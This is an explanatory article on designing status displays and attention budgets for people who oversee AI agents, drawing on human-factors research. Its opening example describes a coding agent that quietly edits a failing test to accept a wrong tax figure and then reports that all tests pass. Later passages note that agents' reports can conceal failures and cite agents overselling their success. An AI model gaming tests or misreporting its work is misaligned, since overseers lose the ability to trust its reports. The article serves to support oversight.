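# Designing status displays for people who oversee AI agents

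## AI agents, their overseers and the displays they watch

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. The task may take minutes or hours, and usually a person, the agent's overseer, is responsible for noticing when something goes wrong and stepping in. Some overseers monitor agents professionally, but many are the people who gave the agent its task. They follow the work through a status display, meaning the screen, light, sound or message that indicates what the agent is doing and whether something needs their attention.

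Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor what the system does and produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, fixed criteria or a law such as the European Union's AI Act requires it. To intervene, a person needs the power to act, such as a stop button, and needs to understand when action is necessary. The display has to provide much of that understanding, often to somebody who is busy with something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and check the safety of the agent's steps at the same time.

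### An hour with a coding agent

Most of the evidence about overseers at work comes from software development. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sampled agent actions from its customers' traffic and found that nearly half were in software development.

Suppose a developer spends an hour with a coding agent, adding downloadable invoices to an online shop. The agent reads the existing code and presents a plan for a new page, a function that produces the invoice and some automatic tests. The developer corrects one point and accepts the plan. The agent then opens files, runs searches and edits code, and between these actions the screen shows a sentence or two of stated reasons. Now and then the agent stops to ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks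 before it runs a command or modifies a file. At the end of the hour, the developer gets a summary, a list of changed files and a note that all tests pass.

Halfway through, however, a test failed because the new function rounded the tax wrongly, and the agent changed the test to accept the wrong figure. The plan did not include this change because the problem had not yet come up. The list of actions showed the change as one more edited file. The agent's stated reason was that the test was out of date, the permission request looked like the dozen before it, and the final note that all tests passed was true. The developer could have found the error on the screen, but nothing made it stand out.

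An agent's report that it changed a test is one line in a lot of text. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, each made up of one user instruction and the work that followed it. Each turn produced on average about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred, along with some 2,400 words of output. Four average turns therefore produce about forty actions and nearly 10,000 words. Experts in the task received about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices. The paper also found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Changing a test is a decision about how, so it belongs to the part of the work that people mostly leave to the agent.

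Many agent turns end too quickly for anyone to usefully watch them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, while one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or longer. A status display matters most in the long turns, because the overseer has time to prevent harm but far too much to read.

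An agent's trace is the record of plans, stated reasons and actions that an overseer sees. The agent generates more information than the trace shows, including, according to Mitchell and colleagues, the values it passes to each tool and its exchanges with other software components. All of this appears quickly, in several places, and some of it changes or disappears before anyone can review it. Even a complete trace can mislead an overseer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that stated reasons may not reflect what drove an action, and that an agent's reports can conceal failures.

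### Three ways to oversee

An overseer can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the work afterwards. A person who approves is usually called "in the loop" and a person who watches "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a more exact distinction from the researchers Kevin Baum and Johann Laux. A process with a person in the loop cannot produce anything without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is outside the normal process but can prevent, change or override its output. The agent therefore waits when an approver leaves the desk but carries on when a watcher does. Someone who reviews the work afterwards has the same corrective role as a watcher, but with a delay. The overseers in that study were tutors who read students' past conversations with an AI system.

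Each position also gives the person different information. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command. In the invoice example, the plan the developer approved had no mistake in it.

Approval may be the safest of these arrangements for a short task. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. On a long task, approving every action becomes impossible. Watching the agent then requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones, and reviewing its work requires a record of what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats approval of every action as unworkable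 on long tasks. It recommends approval at selected points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, combined with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

Developers work in a less orderly way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025. Much of their oversight came before the agent started, when they limited what it could touch and worked out plans with it. They rarely watched it work. When they did, they skimmed or relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. They discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other form of oversight. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because these developers had cut their tasks into small pieces, which an agent finishes quickly. If so, the habit may not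 suit longer tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, whose answers suggest a similar preference for occasional contact. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was that a subtle bug would pass review.

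### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's autonomy study, from February 2026, is the largest attempt so far to measure how people divide their effort between approving an agent's actions and interrupting it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used Claude Code's full auto-approval setting in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

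Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving individual actions and start monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt, so part of the rise in interruptions may come just from the change of setting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

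Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help.

In the data that Baumann and colleagues had gathered by September 2026, users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns, a rate that was stable over time. They pushed back far more often once a turn had finished, after about 46% of prompts, which fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard in their interviews. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, but Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The two studies drew on different users, and the disagreement is unresolved, but an overseer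 would be unwise to rely on the agent to report its own problems.

Software makers are changing their default permission settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's paid plans have used an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Users of these sessions approve very little, so they must oversee the agent by watching or reviewing its work.

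### Hits, misses and false alarms

Counts of approvals and interruptions leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, brings them back in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. *Beyond detection rate* sets out its basic vocabulary for tasks that demand sustained attention. A person judges whether a signal is present, and there are four possible outcomes. For an overseer, the signal is a problem in what the agent does. Imagine an agent that takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are problems:

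| | Overseer steps in | Overseer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action is a problem | 8 hits | 2 misses | 10 |
| Action is sound | 99 false alarms | 891 correct rejections | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are problems, here 1%. This overseer caught 80% of the problems and wrongly stopped 10% of the sound actions. Because sound actions outnumber problems by 99 to one, 99 of the 107 interventions were unnecessary.

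These counts depend on two separate factors. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell problems from sound actions, and the response threshold is how much evidence the overseer wants before stepping in. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. For the table, *d′* is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. People adjust their threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is for them. If the developer gets tired of stopping the agent for nothing and starts to want stronger evidence, *d′* can stay at 2.1 while the counts shift to 5 hits and 17 false alarms. The developer then makes far fewer needless interruptions but misses five problems instead of two.

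A display can change how readily overseers step in or how well they can tell bad actions from legitimate ones, which is their sensitivity. A red label on every edit to a test file would make the developer readier to step in, which would produce more hits but also more false alarms. Showing the old and new expected tax side by side would improve sensitivity by making a bad edit look different from a legitimate one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for a signal that separates bad from unusual, which would also improve sensitivity.

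Real problems are common if ordinary shortfalls count, as the 46% of prompts that drew pushback suggests, but serious misconduct is much rarer. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. These sessions average more than 100 actions each. If every affected session contained one such case, there would be about one case per 6,000 actions, and an overseer with the 10% false-alarm rate in the table would stop about 600 sound actions for each real case.

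### Situation awareness and the design problem

To judge whether an action is a problem, an overseer needs to know what is going on around it. Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex machines call this situation awareness and divide it into three levels. At the lowest level, a person perceives what is happening, for example that the agent has edited a test file. At the next, the person understands what this means for the goal. In this example, the test no longer checks the tax, so a pass doesn't show that the tax is right. At the highest level, the person anticipates what will happen next, which is that the shop will send customers wrong invoices once the code goes live.

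A scrolling list of actions supports perception but leaves the rest to the reader. Understanding is harder for someone who did not do the work. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted to change something as small as a font size, but first spent quite some time working out the agent's code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose situation awareness as they shift from doing a task to passively taking in information about it, yet their role still requires them to step in at the critical moment.

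*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which presents a display for people who program with agents, argues that oversight depends more on making the relevant information accessible at the right time than on exposing more information. Anthropic recommends that agent developers give users "trustworthy visibility" and simple ways to intervene, but does not specify what that visibility should consist of.

Overseers use the same limited attention to notice trouble and to judge it, so a display must make rare trouble noticeable without using up the attention needed to judge it. If the display shows everything, the developer has to find the altered test in 10,000 words. If it flags every edited file, the developer spends the hour dismissing flags and has little patience left for the one that requires working out whether the old tax figure was right.

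## What an attention budget is and how to calculate one

An attention budget compares two amounts of time in the same period: the time an overseer can give to looking, reading and deciding, and the time that the agents and their display demand. To estimate the demand, a designer lists the types of event that call for attention, such as permission requests and finished pieces of work, and multiplies the hourly number of each by the seconds one takes. Moving between tasks also takes time, so the full sum is

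*D* = *n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + … + *kc*

where *D* is the demand in seconds per hour, each *n* is the hourly number of one type of event, each *t* is the time needed to handle one such event, *k* is the number of switches between tasks per hour and *c* is the cost of a switch in seconds. Dividing *D* by the available time gives the overseer's utilisation. At 100%, oversight fills all the available time, and above that some events have to go without a proper look.

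The available time is usually shorter than the hours on shift, because most overseers have other work. AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school of engineering, teaches that workload has four elements: the demands of the task, the effort a person makes, the performance they achieve and the workload they perceive. A budget covers only the demands, so two people with the same budget may find the job very different. Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, is a separate limit, so an overseer with minutes to spare can still forget which agent is doing what.

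Reading alone can use up an attention budget. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average silent reading speed of 238 words per minute. For each instruction from an expert, a coding agent produces roughly 3,200 words, which take about 13 minutes to read at that speed. Three such turns take about 40 minutes. A second agent with as much output would push the total past an hour, so anyone who oversees several agents has to skip most of the text.

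### A developer with three agents

Suppose the developer from the invoice example spends an hour overseeing three coding agents and does nothing else. The figures below are invented, and they apply to each agent:

| Event | Number per hour | Handling time (s) | Switching cost (s) | Total per hour (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permission request | 12 | 5 | 20 | 300 |
| Question from the agent | 2 | 60 | 20 | 160 |
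| Finished turn to review | 4 | 150 | 20 | 680 |
| All events | 18 | | | 1,140 |

Three agents need 3,420 seconds (57 minutes) of attention per hour, so utilisation is 95%. Without the time spent switching, it would be 65%. Permission requests take only a minute per agent to read and answer, but they add another four minutes per agent of switching. Removing them would lower utilisation to 70%, but the developer would lose the chance to refuse a bad command.

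Handling times vary with the task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) recorded average human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds with agents that use websites. Reviewing finished code would normally take much longer.

The table also leaves out the time spent repairing errors that get through. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that hand work to AI, counts this rework as part of the demand. If one finished turn in ten contains an error that later takes the developer ten minutes to fix, each agent adds another 240 seconds per hour, and utilisation rises to 115%. The extra work is easy to miss when customers or another team have to do it. In the invoice example, the shop's accountants might spend an afternoon correcting the tax.

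Two agents that are right about equally often can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At two minutes per review, 100 cases would take 78 minutes with the first system and 59 with the second.

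### Why waiting grows before the hour is full

A demand of 57 minutes seems to fit into an hour, but events don't arrive at even intervals. Two agents may finish at the same moment after ten minutes in which nothing happened. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, applies a standard queueing formula to the requests that agents send to human operators. With a single operator, it simplifies to

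average wait = average handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is utilisation. The wait runs from the moment a request arrives until the operator starts on it. If each request takes a minute on average, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 50% | 1 min |
| 42 | 70% | 2 min 20 s |
| 48 | 80% | 4 min |
| 54 | 90% | 9 min |
| 57 | 95% | 19 min |

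The last row has three more requests per hour than the row above it, and the average wait is ten minutes longer. An operator at 50% utilisation has half an hour free in each hour to clear a cluster of requests. At 95%, only three minutes are free, so the backlog from one busy spell lasts into the next. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely. If every request took exactly a minute, the waits would be half as long but would still climb steeply as utilisation rises.

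*SARC* concludes that designers can't sensibly choose the rule for when an agent calls for help without knowing how many people will answer, because that rule also sets the arrival rate. It also concludes that a request comes too late if the average wait is longer than the time left to undo the action. If the new invoice code goes live five minutes after the agent asks for a check, an overseer at 90% utilisation will usually miss that deadline.

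The formula also assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue is. The developer's three agents stop while they wait, and a stopped agent makes no new requests. The equivalent formula for a group of three gives an average wait of about 48 seconds per event, and each agent does about a fifth less work than it would without a queue. When agents stop to wait, overload mostly reduces productivity. An agent that keeps working while its overseer is busy is more dangerous, because an error can spread during the wait.

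A reasonable starting point is to leave enough slack to keep utilisation at or below 70%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of people who supervise drones, cites earlier experiments in which operators performed significantly worse above that level. The figure comes from vehicle control and may not carry over exactly to AI agents. Very low utilisation is no safer, since AFIT lists boredom and reduced alertness among the effects of having too little to do.

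### How many agents one person can oversee

Researchers in robotics have a simple formula for the number of machines that one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the observation that a robot's performance usually declines while nobody attends to it. The neglect time is how long performance stays above an acceptable minimum. The interaction time is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to a state in which it can work alone. Then

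fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The number of other robots a person can attend to during one robot's neglect time is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding one to that number counts the robot that is working alone.

In the developer's case, each agent works for about 137 seconds between events, and each event takes about 63 seconds, including switching. Fan-out is 137/63 + 1, or about 3.2 agents. Utilisation reaches 100% at that number, so it is an upper limit and a poor target. Keeping utilisation at or below 70% would limit the developer to two agents.

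A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly, and that giving a robot elaborate instructions may take as much time as it later saves. Developers who write a long specification for an agent face the same trade-off. A person who doesn't trust a robot will also step in sooner than its performance requires.

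Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect tolerance to work out what else a person could do in the time a robot leaves free, including running more robots. Interaction time is harder to observe because most of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculated it from measurements of how many robots people could keep active and how long each one stayed active.

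### Needs that nobody notices

The basic fan-out formula assumes that the overseer responds as soon as a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested this assumption with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Each used one of four displays, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

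The researchers divided an aircraft's waiting time into three parts. On average, an aircraft waited 81.5 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another aircraft, and 263.7 seconds while the operator had not noticed that it needed help. This last part made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

Cummings and Mitchell add the queueing and unnoticed waits to the interaction time in the formula. Estimated capacity then falls by 36% even with the most automated display, and by up to 67% with the others. For the developer, the same correction lowers fan-out from 3.2 to 2.1 if each event goes unnoticed for a minute on average.

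One of the displays highlighted upcoming busy periods and showed suggestions for avoiding them. It made things worse, because operators became so occupied with perfecting the schedule that they neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. A panel that predicts trouble could distract an overseer of AI agents in the same way.

The experiment had only three people per display, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The researchers also inferred from an operator's inactivity that a need had gone unnoticed, but the operator may sometimes have been thinking. The exact times therefore mean little outside this simulation, but the size of the gap is still good reason to count the time it takes to notice a need separately in any attention budget.

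### Why people stay with the task they are doing

Overseers often fail to notice that an agent needs them because they are attending to another task. In *Discrete task switching in overload*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) model how people choose between tasks they cannot do at the same time. At each step, a person either continues the current task or switches to a waiting one. Drawing on 31 experiments, the researchers estimate that people stay with the current task about 60% of the time when nothing else favours either choice.

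People are more likely to choose a waiting task if it is easy, interesting, important or hard to overlook. The researchers had enough data to quantify only the effect of difficulty, and found that people chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time. In later experiments with four tasks, people favored an easy, conspicuous task over one they considered more interesting and more important.

The model predicts that a developer will attend to a permission request before a quietly altered test, because the request is conspicuous and takes one click, while the altered test is harder to see and judge. It also suggests that a developer deep in one agent's bug will tend to stay there. Wickens and colleagues describe an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after its pilots became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude. However, the percentages come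 mostly from experiments that used simple laboratory tasks with choices about a second apart, so they may not hold for reviews that last several minutes.

The model predicts whether people switch but not how long they take to reorient afterward. Cummings and Mitchell consider this reorientation part of the interaction time, but they could not measure it because their software recorded which aircraft an operator had selected, not when the operator understood its situation.

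The 20 seconds in the developer's table is therefore a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Three agents would take up 80% of the hour at 10 seconds per switch and 125% at 40 seconds. Existing studies of coding agents mostly report ratings. Of the 16 developers in the experiment by Long and colleagues, 14 had found switching between sessions mentally taxing in their earlier work, and 15 had struggled to reconstruct why an agent had made its decisions.

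Reminders appear to make switching between tasks easier. Wickens and colleagues cite a study of interruptions in a real workplace that found a 28% advantage for tasks with a visual reminder over tasks without one. A display can provide this reminder by keeping a line for each agent with its goal, last decision and open question. Designers can estimate how much time switching adds for their own users by comparing how long the same decision takes someone who has just come from another task and someone who is already following the agent.

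### One pool of attention or several

A budget in seconds treats attention as a single resource, but psychologists disagree about whether it is. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman described attention as one limited pool of mental effort that all tasks draw on. Christopher Wickens proposed instead that people have several partly separate resources, such as those for seeing and hearing, or for spatial and verbal material. In his theory, two tasks interfere most when they need the same resources. This would explain why an experienced driver can hold a conversation but can't safely read a text message.

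If Wickens is right, adding up seconds overstates the demand whenever an overseer can do two things at once. A developer can learn from a short tone that an agent has stopped while still looking at the code. Sound is also better than a visual signal at drawing people away from their current task. Wickens and colleagues estimate from the time people took to switch that an interruption by sound is 12% more salient than a visual one.

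A spoken summary adds less than a tone. It leaves the eyes free but competes with reading, because both use language. The developer also still has to decide whether the old tax figure was right, and Cummings and Mitchell maintain that people solve complex problems only one at a time. Sound can help the overseer notice a need sooner, but it barely reduces the time needed to judge it, so it makes sense to use the simple sum for judgements and to allow for some overlap when the overseer only has to notice something.

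Another weakness of the sum is that it treats the seconds per event as fixed, when people who receive too many requests start to spend less time on each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical safety systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second produces more oversight but a worse outcome, because routine requests use up the attention needed for a dangerous one. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments with people, but they suggest that a measured budget can appear to balance only because the overseer has stopped reading. Designers should therefore base each handling time on how long a careful check takes, not on how long a hurried person currently spends.

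### People who run several agents at once

Most people who use coding agents do not yet face this problem at scale. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of use in June 2026 of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never had two tasks running at once, and most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI, nearly 29% of users had five or more agents running at some point in the week. The researchers say that OpenAI is not typical, but its staff may show where other workplaces are heading.

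Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most commonly in three sessions at once. The developers had usually started a second agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first. All of them said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions added work. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these most consistently. Some discovered that a session had been stuck only when they returned to it.

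The researchers then built a display that plans the work, logs each session and shows which agents need attention. In an experiment, 16 developers worked on short coding projects with and without it. The average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. Their ratings of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7. Neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting agents improved significantly.

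These results probably overstate how many agents a person can properly oversee. The experiment did not require anyone to review code, which is the largest item in the developer's budget above. The display also included a planning tool, so better monitoring accounts for only part of the gain. Both the researchers and the participants were from Microsoft. The experiment does support the conclusion that a display can make agents' needs easier to notice without making their work easier to judge.

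When several agents wait for the same person, answering one also delays the others. If all three of the developer's agents have stopped and one question takes 80 seconds to answer, the agents together lose 240 seconds of work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can look for missing information themselves, ask the person or continue with other parts of the task. The method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and uses these estimates to decide which agent should ask and which question the person should answer first. In simulations, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

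The benefit depends on how scarce the person's attention is. Wang and colleagues also ran AI agents on purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method saved 11% on average over a policy that considered each agent separately, although the savings varied widely between runs. When the person was always available, the method made practically no difference.

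The study recommends that agents keep working after they ask a question, and withdraw it if they find the answer themselves. In the model, letting agents withdraw questions can lead them to ask more often while total costs fall. Questions per hour is therefore a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. A display that lists open questions should remove each one as soon as its agent no longer needs an answer.

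## How people divide glances across a display

People can look directly at only one part of a display at a time, so an overseer watching several panels has to keep shifting their gaze between them. A glance lasts from when the eyes reach a panel until they leave it. During a glance, the overseer may notice a change on another panel in their peripheral vision. Otherwise, they won't see it until they look at that panel.

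Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, described a person watching many instruments as a single channel that switches from one source to the next. He could then treat where people look as an engineering problem about how often to sample a signal.

### Fast instruments attract more glances

Suppose the pointer on a dial swings back and forth once every ten seconds. A person who looks every ten seconds sees it in the same place each time and could conclude that it is not moving. Following the swing takes at least two looks per cycle. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem extends this rule to irregular signals. An observer needs about 2*W* samples per second to reconstruct a signal whose bandwidth, the frequency of its fastest component, is *W* cycles per second, so a dial that moves twice as fast needs twice as many glances.

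Senders tested this on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. According to Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, the students' glances closely followed a straight line:

glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44*W*

The slope is a little steeper than the theory predicts. In later experiments with six dials, Senders found a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61*W*. At 0.48 cycles per second, the fastest dial would get 0.47 glances per second, about half the number the theory requires. The slowest, at 0.03 cycles per second, would get 0.20, more than three times the required number. People may have forgotten where the slow pointers were and gone back to check. They may also have read each pointer's speed along with its position, which would halve the number of glances the theory requires.

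Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and found almost the same pattern. But their participants caught only about half of all crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. A key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing. In theory, one glance about every five seconds is enough to trace a slow pointer, but someone who looks that rarely can easily miss a crossing. An overseer faces the same difficulty with a panel that hardly ever changes.

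The eye tracker also let the researchers compare each glance with what the dial showed at that moment. Participants were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast pointers attracted glances even when moving away from the limit. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) had already suggested that people time their next look at an instrument according to what it showed when they last looked. It also proposed using queueing theory to analyse attention, treating instruments as customers.

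In *Expectancy or Salience*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested whether people use peripheral vision to notice that a pointer is moving fast before they look at it. They showed 33 students the same dials, but in half of the trials a window followed the student's gaze and hid everything outside it. Without peripheral vision, the slope of the line fell from 0.47 to about 0.10, and the share of crossings caught fell from 47% to 31%. Students could still respond to a pointer near its limit once they were looking at that dial, but they no longer turned to fast-moving pointers.

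Movement at the edge of vision therefore explains much of the pattern that Senders attributed to learned expectations, though perhaps not all of it. Participants in Senders's experiments practised for many hours, whereas the students had little chance to learn which dials were fast because each trial lasted one minute and the layout kept changing.

On a status display, a log that scrolls quickly will attract glances whether or not its text matters. A developer with three agents will therefore tend to watch the one that prints the most, even if another is more likely to do harm.

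### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Unlike the dials in these experiments, the panels on a real display differ in importance. An early study of 40 pilots measured an instrument's importance by how often the pilots looked at it. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that they might have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. A model by the researcher Jaime Carbonell allowed for both importance and speed. In the model, the risk at each instrument depends on how serious it would be to miss a problem there and how likely a problem is, which increases with the time since the last look. The best strategy is always to look where the risk is highest.

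The most widely used model today, SEEV, combines four influences: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give its formula for the probability that a person looks at a particular area:

*P* = *s*S − *ef*EF + *ex*EX + *v*V

The capital letters describe the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each influence affects the person. The researchers built the model into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates pilots and other operators, and had to decide how to measure each term.

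Salience (S) is how strongly an event stands out. In MIDAS, only events have salience, so a panel has none until something happens on it. The scale runs from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing.

Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes and head, and it is the only term that reduces the probability of a look. MIDAS calculates it by dividing the angle between the current panel and the next by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Effort influenced glances in Eisma and colleagues' six-dial experiment. The slope of the line was 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle, but 0.44 in the most demanding layout, which had fast dials in opposite corners and slow ones in the middle.

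Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something to change in that area. Modellers usually estimate it from the actual rate of change, which Senders called bandwidth.

Value (V) is how important the information in an area is to the person's tasks. Gore and colleagues calculate it by multiplying each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task, then adding the results. In their cockpit example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and maintaining speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight instrument is relevant only to the second task and has a value of 0.08.

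This formula adds expectancy and value, so an important panel attracts some glances even if nothing ever happens there. A multiplicative version multiplies the two terms instead, as in a calculation of expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability. The two versions give similar results for panels that change fairly often, but differ greatly for signals that are rare and serious.

### Four panels, one of them almost always quiet

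Imagine that the developer from the invoice example has a display with four panels, one of which lists any test that the agent has changed. The panels are close enough together to ignore effort, nothing is flashing, and all weights are 1. The ratings below are invented, and each panel's share of glances is its score divided by the total:

| Panel | Expectancy | Value | Share if added | Share if multiplied |
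|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scrolling log | 1.00 | 0.3 | 28% | 30% |
| Permission requests | 0.70 | 0.7 | 30% | 49% |
| Progress against the plan | 0.50 | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Changes to tests | 0.01 | 1.0 | 22% | 1% |

The panel with the most serious signal gets fewer glances than the scrolling log in either version. If expectancy and value multiply, the developer almost never looks at it, which is reasonable because the panel rarely changes and checking it when it hasn't changed takes time without providing new information.

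The additive version's more reassuring result depends on the developer rating the test panel as highly as a careful designer would. But the developer also has a feature to finish. Suppose finishing it has an importance of 0.8 and checking the agent 0.2. The test panel matters only for checking the agent, so its value drops from 1.0 to 0.2. With the other ratings unchanged, the panel's share of glances falls from 22% to 6%.

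Distance also reduces the panel's share of glances. On a second monitor 45 degrees away, the panel has an effort of 0.5. Even with its original value of 1.0, its share falls to about 12% in the additive version, and its score is below zero in the multiplicative version. A designer could move the panel closer, but events on it would be just as rare. It would be better to put the warning where the developer already looks, such as in a mark beside the permission request, so that they don't have to check a separate place for a rare signal.

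### Whether a change gets noticed

SEEV predicts where people look while nothing unusual is happening. An extension called N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) predicts whether they detect a particular event. A simulated eye moves around the display according to SEEV, making about two fixations per second. When an event appears, with its own salience, expectancy and value, the program records how long the eye takes to reach it. About a thousand runs produce a distribution of noticing times. If the eye does not reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts it as missed.

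A simplified version of this calculation for the four-panel example shows how the chance of missing a change depends on a panel's share of fixations. In 7.5 seconds, the eye makes 15 fixations. If each is an independent draw from the shares in the table and the change does nothing to attract attention, the developer misses a change about 2% of the time on a panel with a 22% share, 40% of the time with a 6% share, and 86% of the time with a 1% share.

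N-SEEV has been used most in aviation research. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) compared the scanning part of the model with the eye movements of pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual attention. They then compared the model's predictions with the results of an experiment on mode annunciators, small labels that show what the autopilot is doing. Across the experiment's conditions, the correlations for noticing time and accuracy were above 0.95.

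The second result is weaker than it looks. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) explains that the modellers ran N-SEEV repeatedly to find settings that matched the data on mode labels, including the 7.5-second limit. The high correlation therefore shows that the model can fit such data, which is easier than predicting them.

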